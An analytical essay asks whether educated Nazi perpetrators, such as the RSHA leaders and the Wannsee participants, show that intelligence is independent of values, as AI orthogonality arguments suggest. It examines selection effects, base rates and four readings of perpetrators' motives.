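# What educated perpetrators show about intelligence and values: selection effects and base rates

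## The inference from educated perpetrators to value-independence

Many of the people who planned and led the atrocities of the twentieth century had university degrees, and some had distinguished careers. Lawyers with doctorates commanded SS shooting squads in the occupied Soviet Union, and physicians picked out prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Historians and philosophers have long asked how education could coexist with such acts. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have cited gifted people with bad morals as evidence that a capable mind can serve any ends. They conclude, or invite the reader to conclude, that an agent's ability tells us little or nothing about its final goals, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. This report calls that claim value-independence, and uses "perpetrator" for anyone who planned, ordered or carried out mass killing or comparable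 organised harm.

A popular version of the inference appears in Frederic Eger's Times of Israel blog post, *The Delusion of Immunity to Racism and Crime*. Eger points to the doctorates held by officials who coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews at the Wannsee Conference in January 1942, and concludes that advanced degrees make nobody immune from racism and crime. A single guilty doctor of law would be enough to support that conclusion, but value-independence is a much stronger claim.

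### Armstrong's list of scientists

A careful version of the inference appears in the philosophy of AI, in Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong begins with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of the highly intelligent human, and observes that their morals have been "all over the map". Oppenheimer was left-wing, von Neumann right-wing, Darwin humanitarian, von Braun amoral, Edison belligerent in business and Newton vindictive. Armstrong then names four who showed what he calls genuinely evil behaviour: Oswald Teichmüller, a mathematician and committed Nazi who organised a boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures at Göttingen; Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who campaigned for an "Aryan" physics; Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people; and Shirō Ishii, the army physician who headed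 Unit 731, the Japanese biological-warfare programme that killed prisoners in experiments.

Armstrong hedges his conclusion. He writes that the examples "hint" that high intelligence does not strongly affect the ethics of scientists, and that the two vary independently "to some extent". He grants that many scientists simply held the conventional views of their time. He also remarks that few scientists were ever in a position to show genuinely evil behaviour. This means that the blameless record of most scientists is weak evidence of their goodness, and that the four names come from a pool of unknown size.

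The four also did quite different kinds of wrong. Only Ishii clearly counts as a perpetrator in the sense given above. Kaczynski killed alone, and Teichmüller and Lenard did their harm as activists and propagandists. These acts required very different levels of planning skill, and it would take some argument to show that they all bear on the same question.

None of this damages the paper's main argument, which does not use the list of scientists. Armstrong's 2012 draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* leaves them out of its opening and starts with the thesis. A note above the draft gives his target as the instinct that if an AI were so smart, "it would figure out the right morality". That instinct seems to be fairly common. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine pre-registered studies, with 3,895 participants in all, on whether people infer a machine's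 morality from its intelligence. A few brilliant and wicked scientists are a fair opening reply to someone who treats the instinct as a certainty, but it is a mistake to take them for more than that.

### Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

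The claim that intelligence and final goals are independent depends on how both terms are defined. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Money is the standard example of an instrumental goal because people want it for what it buys, as Dung (2024) explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*

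For his thesis, Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction and planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at both prediction and planning. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that would move any fully rational being, an agent might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Saying that an educated perpetrator was clever but not wise therefore doesn't refute the thesis. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, explicitly treats wisdom and intelligence as separate properties, either of which can exist without the other.

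Bostrom attaches several caveats. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complex motives. An agent may also need some processing power to connect a set of motives with its decisions, and without that connection it is doubtful that the agent has those motives. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong goes further and says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals, such as the wish to be much less efficient, refer to the intelligence of the agent that has them, and it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated, and an agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong excludes both kinds and keeps a restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less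 any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's own intelligence. This thesis does not cover how goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent.

Armstrong argues for the restricted thesis using computer science and a thought experiment. If achieving a measurable goal brings a reward, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, will pursue that goal, whatever it is. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines such an agent, with its impossible resources, designing a more modest one that could exist in the real world and would serve the same goal. Denying that this could succeed means holding that, for some goal, no efficient real-world algorithm is possible, so that even a human society with a million years, ample resources and every motive to build one would have to fail. That seems a very strong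 claim. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it does not depend on how scientists have actually behaved.

### Three claims that pass for one

People who cite educated perpetrators may be drawing any of three conclusions. Naming each one helps, because evidence that would settle one can be useless for another.

**The possibility claim** is that an able agent with bad final goals can exist. It fails only if something, such as a proof or a law of psychology, rules out that combination. One genuine case establishes the claim, but the person must have been able in Bostrom's sense and must have wanted the harm, or something inseparable from it, for its own sake. More cases help only because the first might not be genuine. Suppose there are ten candidates, each with a 30% chance of being genuine. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.7^10, or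 about 97%. If the doubts have a common source, such as the possibility that all ten acted out of ambition rather than conviction, ten cases could be hardly better than one.

**The no-correlation claim** is the statistical claim that ability and values do not vary together in some population. It has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population, a measure of ability and a measure of values. Values are hard to measure because they have no natural order from low to high, so a researcher has to choose a scale, such as willingness to harm strangers. Testing the claim then requires a sample in which good and bad people at every level of ability had a fair chance of appearing.

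Hand-picked cases of educated perpetrators cannot show that values are independent of intelligence, however many there are. If one in a thousand highly able people would take part in an atrocity given the chance, the same rate as among everyone else, a million such people would include a thousand potential perpetrators. If ability instead protected strongly against taking part, and the rate were one in ten thousand, there would still be a hundred. Either group could fill a list of four or forty names, so a reader shown only the list cannot tell whether ability protects. The opposite inference, from the great scientists who opposed Hitler, has the same defect when it rests on examples alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis but not the bare possibility that Bostrom asserts, has drawn on this inference.

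Even a correlation of exactly zero between intelligence and morality would not establish that values are fully independent of intelligence. Intelligent people might be as moral as everyone else on average but vary less in their values, with fewer very good and very bad people among them. Knowing someone's intelligence would then still provide some information about their final goals.

**The no-push claim** is that ability gives no push towards good values, even at levels far beyond any human. Most of the philosophical argument about superintelligence concerns this claim. Dung defends a version of it that allows for a superintelligent agent that understands morality and can reconsider its aims. He argues that if the agent's only final goal is G, and G has nothing to do with being moral, then giving up G would make G less likely to come about. In most situations, the agent therefore has no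 instrumental reason to give up G, and it could keep pursuing G while knowing what morality demands. Similarly, a footballer's wish for his team to win gives him no reason to acquire a wish that might lead him to join the other side.

Opponents attack the assumption that goals change only for instrumental reasons. Dung reports that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, and infer that a superintelligence could surely do so too. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that their objection leaves the standard argument for existential risk from AI intact. The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an agent capable of taking over the world would have to discover facts of mathematics and logic, and so could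 presumably discover moral facts too. On this view, imagining a brilliant agent devoted to paperclips proves little, because it leaves open whether the agent would come to see that paperclips are not worth the devotion. Dung would answer that the agent could see this without being moved by it.

Evidence about perpetrators can contribute very little to that dispute. A brilliant perpetrator shows that human intelligence is not sufficient for goodness, but intelligence could still push people toward goodness and be outweighed by fear, resentment or ideology. That push might also be weak across the human range of intelligence and strong above it, or it might exist in humans for reasons specific to humans. Resolving the dispute would require a good theory of how goals form and change in a given kind of mind, and tests of that theory at increasing levels of ability.

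### From "possible" to "probable"

Writers on the orthogonality thesis often start with a claim about what is possible and end with one about what is probable, and the thesis's name makes the two easy to confuse. In geometry, orthogonal axes are at right angles, but in statistics people commonly take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". A chart of heights and weights has its axes at right angles and room for a dot anywhere, yet real people fall along a diagonal band. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, while value-independence is about how often those combinations occur.

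Bostrom partly recognized this danger. In a footnote, he says that nearly any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. This opinion about which combinations are likely is based on engineering considerations that are not part of the orthogonality thesis.

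Armstrong's wording is easier to misread. For agents that people could build, he falls back on what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". If the stress falls on "could", this means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Many readers will take it to mean that intelligence is no guide to goals, a much stronger claim that does not follow. His closing advice, that we cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent, is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that superintelligence does not guarantee morality, or that it is no evidence of morality. The first does not imply the second, since evidence can be useful without being a guarantee, as a weather forecast is.

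The ambiguity persists in recent work. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, summarises the thesis as roughly "no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals", then explains this as meaning that a very capable system is not guaranteed to have any particular goals. The explanation is weaker than the summary, which sounds like a claim of independence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the thesis in the strong sense, as an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values, and rejects it, arguing that evolved organisms learn what they need to survive, so their intelligence is bound up with values from the start. That may well be true of organisms, but it is an objection only to independence among evolved creatures and does not refute the possibility claim. *Architectural Wisdom*, published two months earlier, reads Bostrom in the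 weak sense, on which a superintelligence with a corrupt objective is "a coherent possibility".

A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay about AI design, corrects its opening paragraph by noting that the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals need not be confounded, not that they must not be.

With perpetrators, the slide begins when a writer names Ishii and the reader agrees that a capable person can do monstrous things. A page later, the writer treats intelligence as carrying no information about values. The reader may feel that the example established this too, although nothing the writer has said supports it.

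### The inference in premises

Laid out in full, the argument from educated perpetrators to value-independence in AI has five premises.

1. These people were able.
2. Their acts express their final values.
3. Those values were bad, or arbitrary.
4. The cases represent able people in general.
5. What holds of humans holds of AI.

For humans, the possibility claim requires only that premises 1 to 3 be true of one person. The no-correlation claim also requires premise 4. Any conclusion about machines requires some form of premise 5. The no-push claim requires a strong form of it, and also an inference from human levels of ability to levels no human has reached.

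Premise 1 is secure for a Nobel laureate and less so for an official about whom we know only that he held a doctorate. Armstrong's paper, perhaps without his noticing, gives a reason to doubt Premise 2. To show how varied instrumental goals are, he observes later in the paper that employees of a corporation or bureaucracy will perform extreme tasks for the money that their final goals require, and his first example is organising the logistics of genocides. If that description fits a given official, his crimes show what he was prepared to do for pay and promotion, and his final goals may have been entirely ordinary.

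Premise 3 combines two separate ideas, that ability is compatible with bad goals and that it is compatible with any goal. The orthogonality thesis covers arbitrary goals, even ones as strange as counting sand. The aims usually ascribed to perpetrators are national greatness, racial purity, revenge and rank. These are bad, or have been put to terrible use, but they are familiar human aims and far from a random sample of everything an agent could want. A hundred educated nationalists would show that ability is compatible with nationalism, but would leave open whether it is compatible with every other goal.

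Premise 4 is statistical, and an everyday example shows what it involves. A nurse notices that fifteen of the last twenty cyclists admitted to her ward had been wearing helmets, and she concludes that helmets do not protect people. But suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 cyclists in her town wear helmets. The base rate, which is how common a trait is in the population the cases came from, is then 90%. If helmets made no difference to who was admitted, she should expect about eighteen of the twenty patients to have worn one, rather than the fifteen she saw.

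The denominator is everyone who could have become a case, including those who did not. Fifteen of the 9,000 helmeted riders were admitted, or one in 600, and five of the 1,000 bareheaded riders, or one in 200. Helmeted riders were admitted at a third of the rate of bareheaded riders, although they filled three quarters of the beds. Even these rates could mislead if ambulance crews take the worst head injuries to a specialist hospital across town, because the ward would then receive fewer bareheaded riders for a reason unrelated to how safe they were. This is a selection effect, a pattern in a sample caused by how its members came to be in it.

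The list of scientists raises all three difficulties. Nobody can read a rate from it without knowing how many scientists had the opportunity to do great evil, so Armstrong's remark that few of them had it matters a great deal. Four evildoers would be one in ten if forty scientists had the opportunity, but one in a thousand if four thousand did. Selection also affects the evidence. In a footnote on the range of human motives, Armstrong says that famous people are a reduced sample, since their societies generally had to allow them to rise. He uses the point to suggest that the true range is wider than biographies show. But he also chose the scientists on his list as examples of moral variety, so the list would show variety even if most scientists had similar morals.

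Premise 5 also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a machine could have any final goal that some human of similar ability has had. Armstrong finds this reasonable, partly because a sufficiently faithful digital copy of a human mind would have that person's goals. Together with one genuine case, this form extends the possibility claim to machines. In the stronger form, any relation between ability and values among people also holds among machines. Relying on this would be risky even with perfect data about people, because the relation might come from schooling, the company that able people keep, or evolved sympathies, and a machine might have none of these.

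## What a perpetrator's degree and deeds reveal about ability and final values

Lists of educated perpetrators usually treat a man's degree as evidence of his ability and his crimes as evidence of what he wanted. Neither is good evidence on its own, because getting a degree in Germany before 1933 depended on much besides ability, and people with very different final goals can commit the same crime.

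### What a German degree measured

In the summer of 1931, German universities and similar institutions had 134,767 students, or 20.8 for every 10,000 inhabitants, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Studierende an wissenschaftlichen Hochschulen*. That counts only people studying at one time, but if a course took four years and each year's births made up about 2% of the population, roughly one young person in forty went to university.

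Ability helped decide who went to university, but so did sex and money. Women made up only 15.7% of students in 1931, and in the Bismarck era Prussian universities had not admitted them at all, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Students Attending Universities and Other Institutions of Higher Learning in Prussia (1869–1912)*. More and more students came from the lower middle class, but applicants still normally needed the leaving certificate of an academic secondary school, and most of those schools charged fees. A judge's son of middling ability therefore had a much better chance of a doctorate than a labourer's gifted daughter. Jews could also study, and made up 6.3% of students at Prussian universities in 1924–25, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported.

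State examinations, not a doctorate, qualified a person to practise law. The satirist Kurt Tucholsky withdrew from the first of these examinations in 1913 and applied to the University of Jena for a law doctorate instead. The degree seems to have been common. In 1927 a printing firm near Leipzig issued Noske's *Dreitausend juristische Dissertationen in eigener Buchdruckerei hergestellt*, whose title means "three thousand law dissertations produced in our own printing works". Schroeder (2018), in *Theodor Mommsen, die Heidelberger Juristische Fakultät und ihre „Doktorfabrik“*, deals with an earlier period, when Heidelberg's law faculty was known as a "doctor factory" and awarded degrees to absent candidates. This evidence doesn't show how hard a candidate of the 1920s had to work for the degree.

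Studies of modern populations usually find a correlation of around 0.5 between schooling and measured intelligence, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the same was true in Weimar Germany and both traits followed a bell curve, people two standard deviations above average in schooling, roughly the threshold for the top fortieth, would on average be only one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence. About one in eight of them would be below average. The true correlation may have been lower, because many able people were kept out of higher education by their sex or lack of money.

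Even an academic career did not guarantee sound judgement. Johann Paul Kremer taught anatomy at Münster, held a doctorate in philosophy, and served as a physician at Auschwitz for three months in 1942. *Distortions of Normativity* (Pauer-Studer and Velleman, 2010) quotes from his diary, in which he also planned a book to prove that white blood cells are remnants of decaying tissue.

People's deeds are better evidence of their ability than their titles. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading men of the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), the SS body formed in 1939 that organised much of the Holocaust. Yad Vashem's *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, a review of Wildt's book, describes them as "unusually well educated, capable and ambitious". They ran a large office whose structure kept changing to suit the war, which took real planning skill. Premise 1 is therefore fairly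 safe for the heads of departments, even if we disregard their doctorates.

But Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers prediction as well as planning, and these men were badly wrong about the subject that mattered most. The historian George C. Browder writes that the "Jewish experts" of the SD, the SS intelligence service, started with an antisemitic theory and collected whatever confirmed it. He thinks they may have seen truth as something that authority reveals and the researcher then proves. Such a man could plan a deportation very well and still be poor at testing the belief he gave as the reason for it.

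### Arendt, Lozowick and Wildt on the perpetrators' minds

Adolf Eichmann is the subject of the best-known account of a perpetrator's mind, Hannah Arendt's trial report *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. He managed the deportations from his RSHA office, but he does not belong on a list of educated perpetrators because he was not an educated professional, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Who's Afraid of the Intellectuals?* (2013). Arendt thought him thoughtless but not stupid. She meant that he could not see things from anyone else's standpoint, and she concluded that he "never realized what he was doing". Over months of questioning, for example, he explained to a Jewish policeman why the SS had never promoted him above lieutenant colonel, and he apparently expected sympathy.

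If Arendt is right, Eichmann is a poor example for the claim that values are independent of ability. Someone who cannot imagine how his interrogator will take his story lacks part of the ability to predict well. Eichmann's case would then involve a gap in ability as well as bad conduct, and would not show what a man without that gap might want.

Yaacov Lozowick, chief archivist at Yad Vashem, wrote *Hitler's Bureaucrats* to refute Arendt. He studied Eichmann's department in Berlin and its offices in Holland, France and Hungary, and concluded that the staff were "completely aware of what they were doing". They hated Jews, took initiative far beyond what their jobs required, and hid information from people who might have objected. Lozowick takes this secrecy as proof that they knew their work was wrong by any standard except the regime's.

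In his review of the book, Browder accepts that the hatred was real and that Arendt misjudged Eichmann, but he doubts the argument from secrecy, because adults mislead children for their own good without feeling guilty and few people think it wrong to outwit an enemy. He finds the men's unguarded moments more revealing. Otto Hunsche had a reputation as an absolute enemy of the Jews, but he became very emotional while dictating something about the extermination of children, and said that nobody with children of his own could do this to someone else's.

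The RSHA leaders Wildt studied were different again. They had joined radical nationalist circles as students, despised doubt and academic distance, and believed that history had given them a mission. Arndt (2007), in *Knowing No Limits*, sums up Wildt's cases as "neither mindless bureaucrats nor half-educated fanatics". Arendt and Lozowick directly contradict each other, but Wildt was writing mostly about other men, and Arendt also observed that the heads of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS killing units, belonged to an intellectual elite. Even if she was right about Eichmann, which seems doubtful on the evidence, Wildt could still be right about Eichmann's superiors.

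Even if Wildt is right that the typical educated perpetrator was a committed man, it is unclear what he was committed to for its own sake.

### Four readings of one official

Imagine an RSHA official with a doctorate in law who organises deportations in 1942, does it well and never asks for a transfer. At least four accounts of his motives fit these facts:

- **Hatred.** He wanted the killing for its own sake.
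- **False threat.** He wanted his people to be safe, and he wrongly believed that Jews were about to destroy them.
- **Career.** He wanted rank, income or reputation, and was indifferent to the victims.
- **Distorted code.** He wanted to do his duty, and his society had given him a corrupt idea of what duty required.

A perpetrator's work may reveal little about the person doing it. When the fanatical antisemite Theodor Dannecker left his post in occupied France, a nonentity replaced him. Lozowick argues that the new man did the job so well that nobody could have told from the results that anything had changed.

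If hatred was the official's motive, he is the kind of example the argument needs, an able man with a terrible final goal. Genuine examples may be rarer than they seem. By Lozowick's own description, the men thought that getting rid of the Jews would be good for Germany, so it was at least partly a means to that end. The history also counts against a settled wish to kill. Until the middle of 1941 the Nazi leadership still planned to expel the Jews, and in May 1940 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had rejected physical extermination as "un-German and impossible", as Pauer-Studer and Velleman recount. According to the publisher's description in The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *An Uncompromising Generation*, the English edition of Wildt's book, none of the RSHA men envisioned systematic annihilation at first.

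However, people can come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted as a means, as a miser does with money. Dannecker's first serious love was a Jewish neighbour, and their families were close until hers moved away in 1930. Someone who knew him in 1936–37, when he was already an SD expert on Jews, remembered him as a fanatical Jew-hater. His hatred may have become entirely sincere, but its target came from his surroundings. If so, he used his ability for an end that was bad but not arbitrary.

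On the false-threat reading, perpetrators went wrong in their beliefs, so their crimes do not show ability serving bad final goals. Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist who served in a killing unit in the Soviet Union, wrote to his wife that the war would decide whether the German people survived, and that the enemy's bombing showed what would happen if they lost. Nazi broadcasts had been presenting the war in these terms for months. Wanting one's people to survive is among the most common human values. Education may have made the mistaken beliefs worse. According to the Hannah Arendt Center, Christian Ingrao's study of eighty graduates in the SD found that the line between research and political activism was already eroding in their dissertations.

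This reading has two problems. People readily believe in threats from those they already hate, so the false belief may be a product of the hatred rather than an alternative explanation. And even a sincere belief in a Jewish conspiracy does not explain shooting infants unless the killer also gives their lives very little weight, so the explanation probably has to include some difference in values.

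Wildt's evidence supports the career reading well. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, even the best-qualified graduates had poor prospects. The Nazi takeover suddenly opened up careers, and according to Arndt, this ended the last doubts of some who had despised the party's vulgarity. Browder thinks that many SS men, perhaps most, "simply wore the ideology" as part of the job, and could be as inventive as any believer while they held it. Kremer's ambitions were scientific. He picked out starving prisoners whose tissues interested him and asked an orderly to tell him when each was to die. On this reading, the official's lack of concern for certain people set him apart. He used his ability to serve whoever could promote him, which is alarming, but the ends he valued for themselves were familiar ones.

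Pauer-Studer and Velleman, who proposed the distorted-code reading, argue that nobody can apply an abstract principle such as "respect persons" without first describing the situation, and that people learn from their society which features of a situation matter and what words like "respect" mean in practice. A regime can corrupt those descriptions without changing the principles. When new SS doctors at Auschwitz protested that selecting people for death was not a physician's job, older colleagues asked whether doctors didn't also have to select among the wounded in battle. The older doctors had learned to see the selections as triage. Eichmann could state Kant's categorical imperative fairly accurately, and he regarded his refusal to spare Jews with influential friends as proof that he acted from duty.

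The philosopher Barbara Herman, whose account of moral judgement they build on, disagrees about how complete the corruption was. She told them that the perpetrators still had access to a richer culture, enough to make them doubt what the regime taught and to make them responsible for their false beliefs. Her point is especially strong for the educated, who had read more of that culture than most.

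Pauer-Studer and Velleman say that the moral inversion was not at the level of fundamental principles, and that it depended on a lie about a war between races and on roles, such as the physician's, that did not fit the situation. This is a much weaker claim than that a society can make anything feel like duty. If the stronger claim were true, able people would serve whatever ends their society chose, which would come close to showing that ability can serve arbitrary ends.

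Private letters do not always settle which reading is right. In a single letter of October 1942, Kretschmer told his family that the posting would be wonderful but for his "stupid thoughts" about what the unit was doing, since it let him provide well for them, which fits the career reading. He also wrote that the killing was the only way to make the German people secure, which fits the false-threat reading, and that being unable to bear the sight of the dead was a weakness to overcome by practice, which fits the distorted-code reading. Quite possibly all three readings were true of him.

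### Correcting the beliefs or removing the rewards

A better way to separate the motives is to ask what the man would have done if someone had convinced him that the Jews posed no threat, or if the work had brought no pay, promotion or approval.

| Motive | With his beliefs corrected | With the rewards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred | Carries on and finds another justification | Carries on where he can |
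| False threat | Stops | Carries on, as volunteers do in wartime |
| Career | Carries on | Stops or asks for a transfer |
| Distorted code | Stops if his idea of duty depended on the false belief | Carries on out of duty |

Nobody ran this experiment, but a few cases come close. Kremer is the closest to a man with corrected beliefs, at least about race. He wrote in his diary that there is no such thing as Aryan or Jewish science, and he never expressed hatred of the victims. Yet he attended fourteen gassings, in which more than 10,000 people died, so the false-threat reading fits him poorly. He wrote the remark about science after leaving Auschwitz, though, when he had just learned that he had lost a professorship over a paper that conflicted with racial doctrine, so wounded pride may have strengthened his scepticism.

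The best evidence of what perpetrators do when rewards are removed comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 men who shot around 40,000 Jews in occupied Poland. Before the first massacre, their commander, Major Trapp, told them they could opt out, and few did. Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, warns against concluding that the rest approved, because authority can work without any threat of punishment. He gives more weight to cases where Germans killed Jews against orders to keep them alive. Someone who kills only to please his superiors should stop when they forbid it. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, two authorities disagreed about whether to continue giving electric shocks, and no participant continued.

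Zangwill says this argument assumes that more than an extreme minority disobeyed, that they weren't killing for pleasure, and that they weren't simply carrying on under earlier orders. The assumption about pleasure matters because enjoying something is different from approving of it. A man can enjoy cruelty that he thinks is wrong, and a rat-catcher can think his work is worthwhile but find it disgusting. Reports that killers laughed or were sickened therefore don't establish whether they believed the killing was right. Even if all the assumptions hold, the disobedience counts mainly against the view that they killed to advance their careers. Hatred, fear of a threat and a warped sense of duty could each lead someone to kill without permission.

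Dannecker's successor in France may have been the opposite kind. According to Browder, his first act was to cancel a deportation train when difficulties arose, and Eichmann had to stiffen his resolve with threats and trickery. He seems more like a man who would do the job while it was easy than a man with a mission. The difference between him and Dannecker showed only when something went wrong, and most accounts of perpetrators describe what they did when things were going well.

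Zangwill reports that all those hanged at Nuremberg died believing they had done right, and quotes Hermann Göring's claim that his only motive was "ardent love for my people". "All" is probably too strong, since Hans Frank, who was hanged with them, had spoken in court of Germany's guilt. The leading Nazis had little left to gain when they spoke about their motives, but condemned men still care about how posterity will see them. Even so, Göring's claim is some evidence that he did not pursue evil for its own sake, and it fits the false-threat and distorted-code readings well.

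### What the RSHA men did after the war

Germany's defeat in 1945 ended the RSHA and every reward for persecuting Jews. Wildt found that most of the RSHA's leading men largely escaped the courts and resumed ordinary lives in West Germany, but that they "did not turn into democrats", in Arndt's words. His explanation is that such men could act on their beliefs only through an institution without legal limits, and that a state with such limits contained them.

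The finding matters for preventing atrocities, but it hardly distinguishes the four motives. A man who hated Jews would have lived quietly because he no longer had the power to harm them and trying would have sent him to prison. A man who feared a Jewish threat might have lost his fear, or kept it and been unable to act on it. A careerist would have looked for the best job the new state could offer. A man with a distorted sense of duty no longer had anyone to give him criminal orders.

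The strength of such evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a careerist had a 95% chance of living quietly after the war and a hater had a 90% chance. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a perpetrator seemed equally likely to be either, learning that he lived quietly would raise the probability that he was a careerist from 50% to about 51%.

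We learn slightly more from the men's failure to become democrats. It counts against the most charitable version of the false-threat reading, in which a decent man learns the truth and is horrified. But losing the war did not show anyone that the conspiracy was imaginary, and a believer could even take the defeat as proof of it. A careerist had good reason to obey a democracy without coming to believe in it.

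Hans Rössner's later career shows how hard it is to infer final values from deeds. He had written a dissertation attacking Jewish influence on the circle of the poet Stefan George, and then handled cultural policy at the RSHA. After the war he became a director at Arendt's German publisher, where he professed great admiration for her. He also tried to talk her out of calling the heroine of one of her books a Jewess in the subtitle, and five weeks after her death he decided not to reprint *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. Arndt sees a continuing wish to remove Jews from German culture, and his objection to the subtitle does suggest one. But as a former RSHA official, he also had selfish reasons for not reprinting a book about Eichmann.

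People who met these men after the war could badly misjudge them. Martin Sandberger had led a killing unit and shot many people himself, but democratic and antifascist politicians campaigned for his pardon because they could not believe that such an exceptionally bright man had done it. They were inferring good values from ability, which lists of educated perpetrators are meant to discourage.

### Which of the three claims each reading supports

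None of the four readings refutes the possibility claim, the no-correlation claim or the no-push claim. They differ in how much support they give.

Hatred is the only reading that clearly supports the possibility claim, because it alone makes the harm a final goal. If the official acted on a false belief in a threat, he is no evidence for the claim. If he was a careerist, he does not strictly support it either, since he would have been equally content to organise food supplies for the same pay and rank. He does support the related claim that someone can be very able and care nothing for whole groups of people, which for many practical purposes is just as worrying. On the distorted-code reading, he supports the possibility claim if he had come to want racial purity for itself, but not if he still valued duty and merely misapplied it.

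No interpretation of a single man's motives supports the no-correlation claim, but these interpretations do reveal a problem with testing it. A researcher who scored all four officials as having "bad values" because they signed the same orders would be combining hatred, error, indifference and misplaced duty in one measure. The careerist might have scored well under a decent government.

The readings of a perpetrator's motives differ on where a push from intelligence towards good values would have had to act. In a man who hated, any such push was too weak to prevail. Better values might have changed little in a man who feared an imaginary threat, who needed to be more willing to question what everyone around him believed. The careerist's intelligence brought no concern for strangers. A man with a distorted moral code may be the worst case, because intelligence can strengthen his error. Eichmann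 needed some grasp of Kant to treat his refusal to make exceptions as a virtue.

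## Base rates and the missing denominator

Even if historians established that every leading man in the RSHA wanted the killing for its own sake, we wouldn't know whether ability makes such wishes more common, less common or neither, because that also depends on people who never worked for the RSHA.

Writers on educated perpetrators usually report what share of the perpetrators had degrees. The figure that matters is the share of people with degrees who became perpetrators. The two can differ greatly. In Wildt's study, about 147 of the 221 RSHA leaders (67%) had been to university. If Germany had half a million male graduates in 1939, a round number chosen only for illustration, those 147 men were about 0.03% of them.

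The 0.03% is not much use by itself either. It leaves out graduates who took part elsewhere, such as camp doctors and officials in the occupied territories. It is tiny mainly because the RSHA had only a few hundred leading posts, so hardly anyone of any background held one. To learn something about values, we would have to compare it with the rate for non-graduates who had the same chance of taking part.

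### Degrees and doctorates among the RSHA's leaders

About 3,000 people worked for the RSHA in Berlin, but that number includes secretaries and junior officials. About 400 men and one woman held the leading posts, and Wildt's 221 are the ones who worked there more or less continuously.

*The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*, by the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team, includes extracts from Wildt's own article, which says that one-third of the RSHA's leaders had doctorates and that these men made up half of those who had studied. That is about 74 men. Arndt writes in his review that two-thirds of the leaders attended a university "and 50 percent received doctorates", which could be misread as half of all the leaders. That reading gives about 110 men and overstates the number by about 50%.

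The extracts are less clear about how many had finished a degree. According to one passage, two-thirds of the leaders completed their degrees, but according to a later one, two-thirds attended university. Some students leave without a degree, so the share of graduates may have been a little under two-thirds.

Wildt's sample covers only 221 of about 400 leaders. If none of the others had studied at university, the overall share would be 37%, and if all of them had, it would be about 81%. The true share is probably much closer to Wildt's figure than to either extreme. According to the project description *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), which covers about 400 biographies, most of these people had university degrees and many had doctorates.

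A different choice of perpetrators would have produced a different picture. In *Nazi Germany's New Aristocracy*, Ziegler (1990) used thousands of personnel files to study the men who became SS officers between 1925 and 1939. He found a socially mixed group, with young graduates serving beside former gardeners, mechanics and office clerks. Wildt studied what Yad Vashem calls a "selected elite" within the SS. His two-thirds figure therefore applies only to the leaders of one head office, not to the SS as a whole, let alone to everyone who took part in the Holocaust.

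### Eight doctorates at the Wannsee Conference

The other well-known statistic comes from the Wannsee Conference, which fifteen senior officials attended. Jasch and Kreutzmüller report in *The Participants* that ten of the fifteen had been to university and eight had doctorates. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had not finished secondary school.

Jasch and Kreutzmüller add context that people who cite the figure tend to leave out. A doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today. Eight of the men had studied law, which was not unusual at the top of the German administration, and the organisers needed the consent of the ministries, many of whose officials were lawyers.

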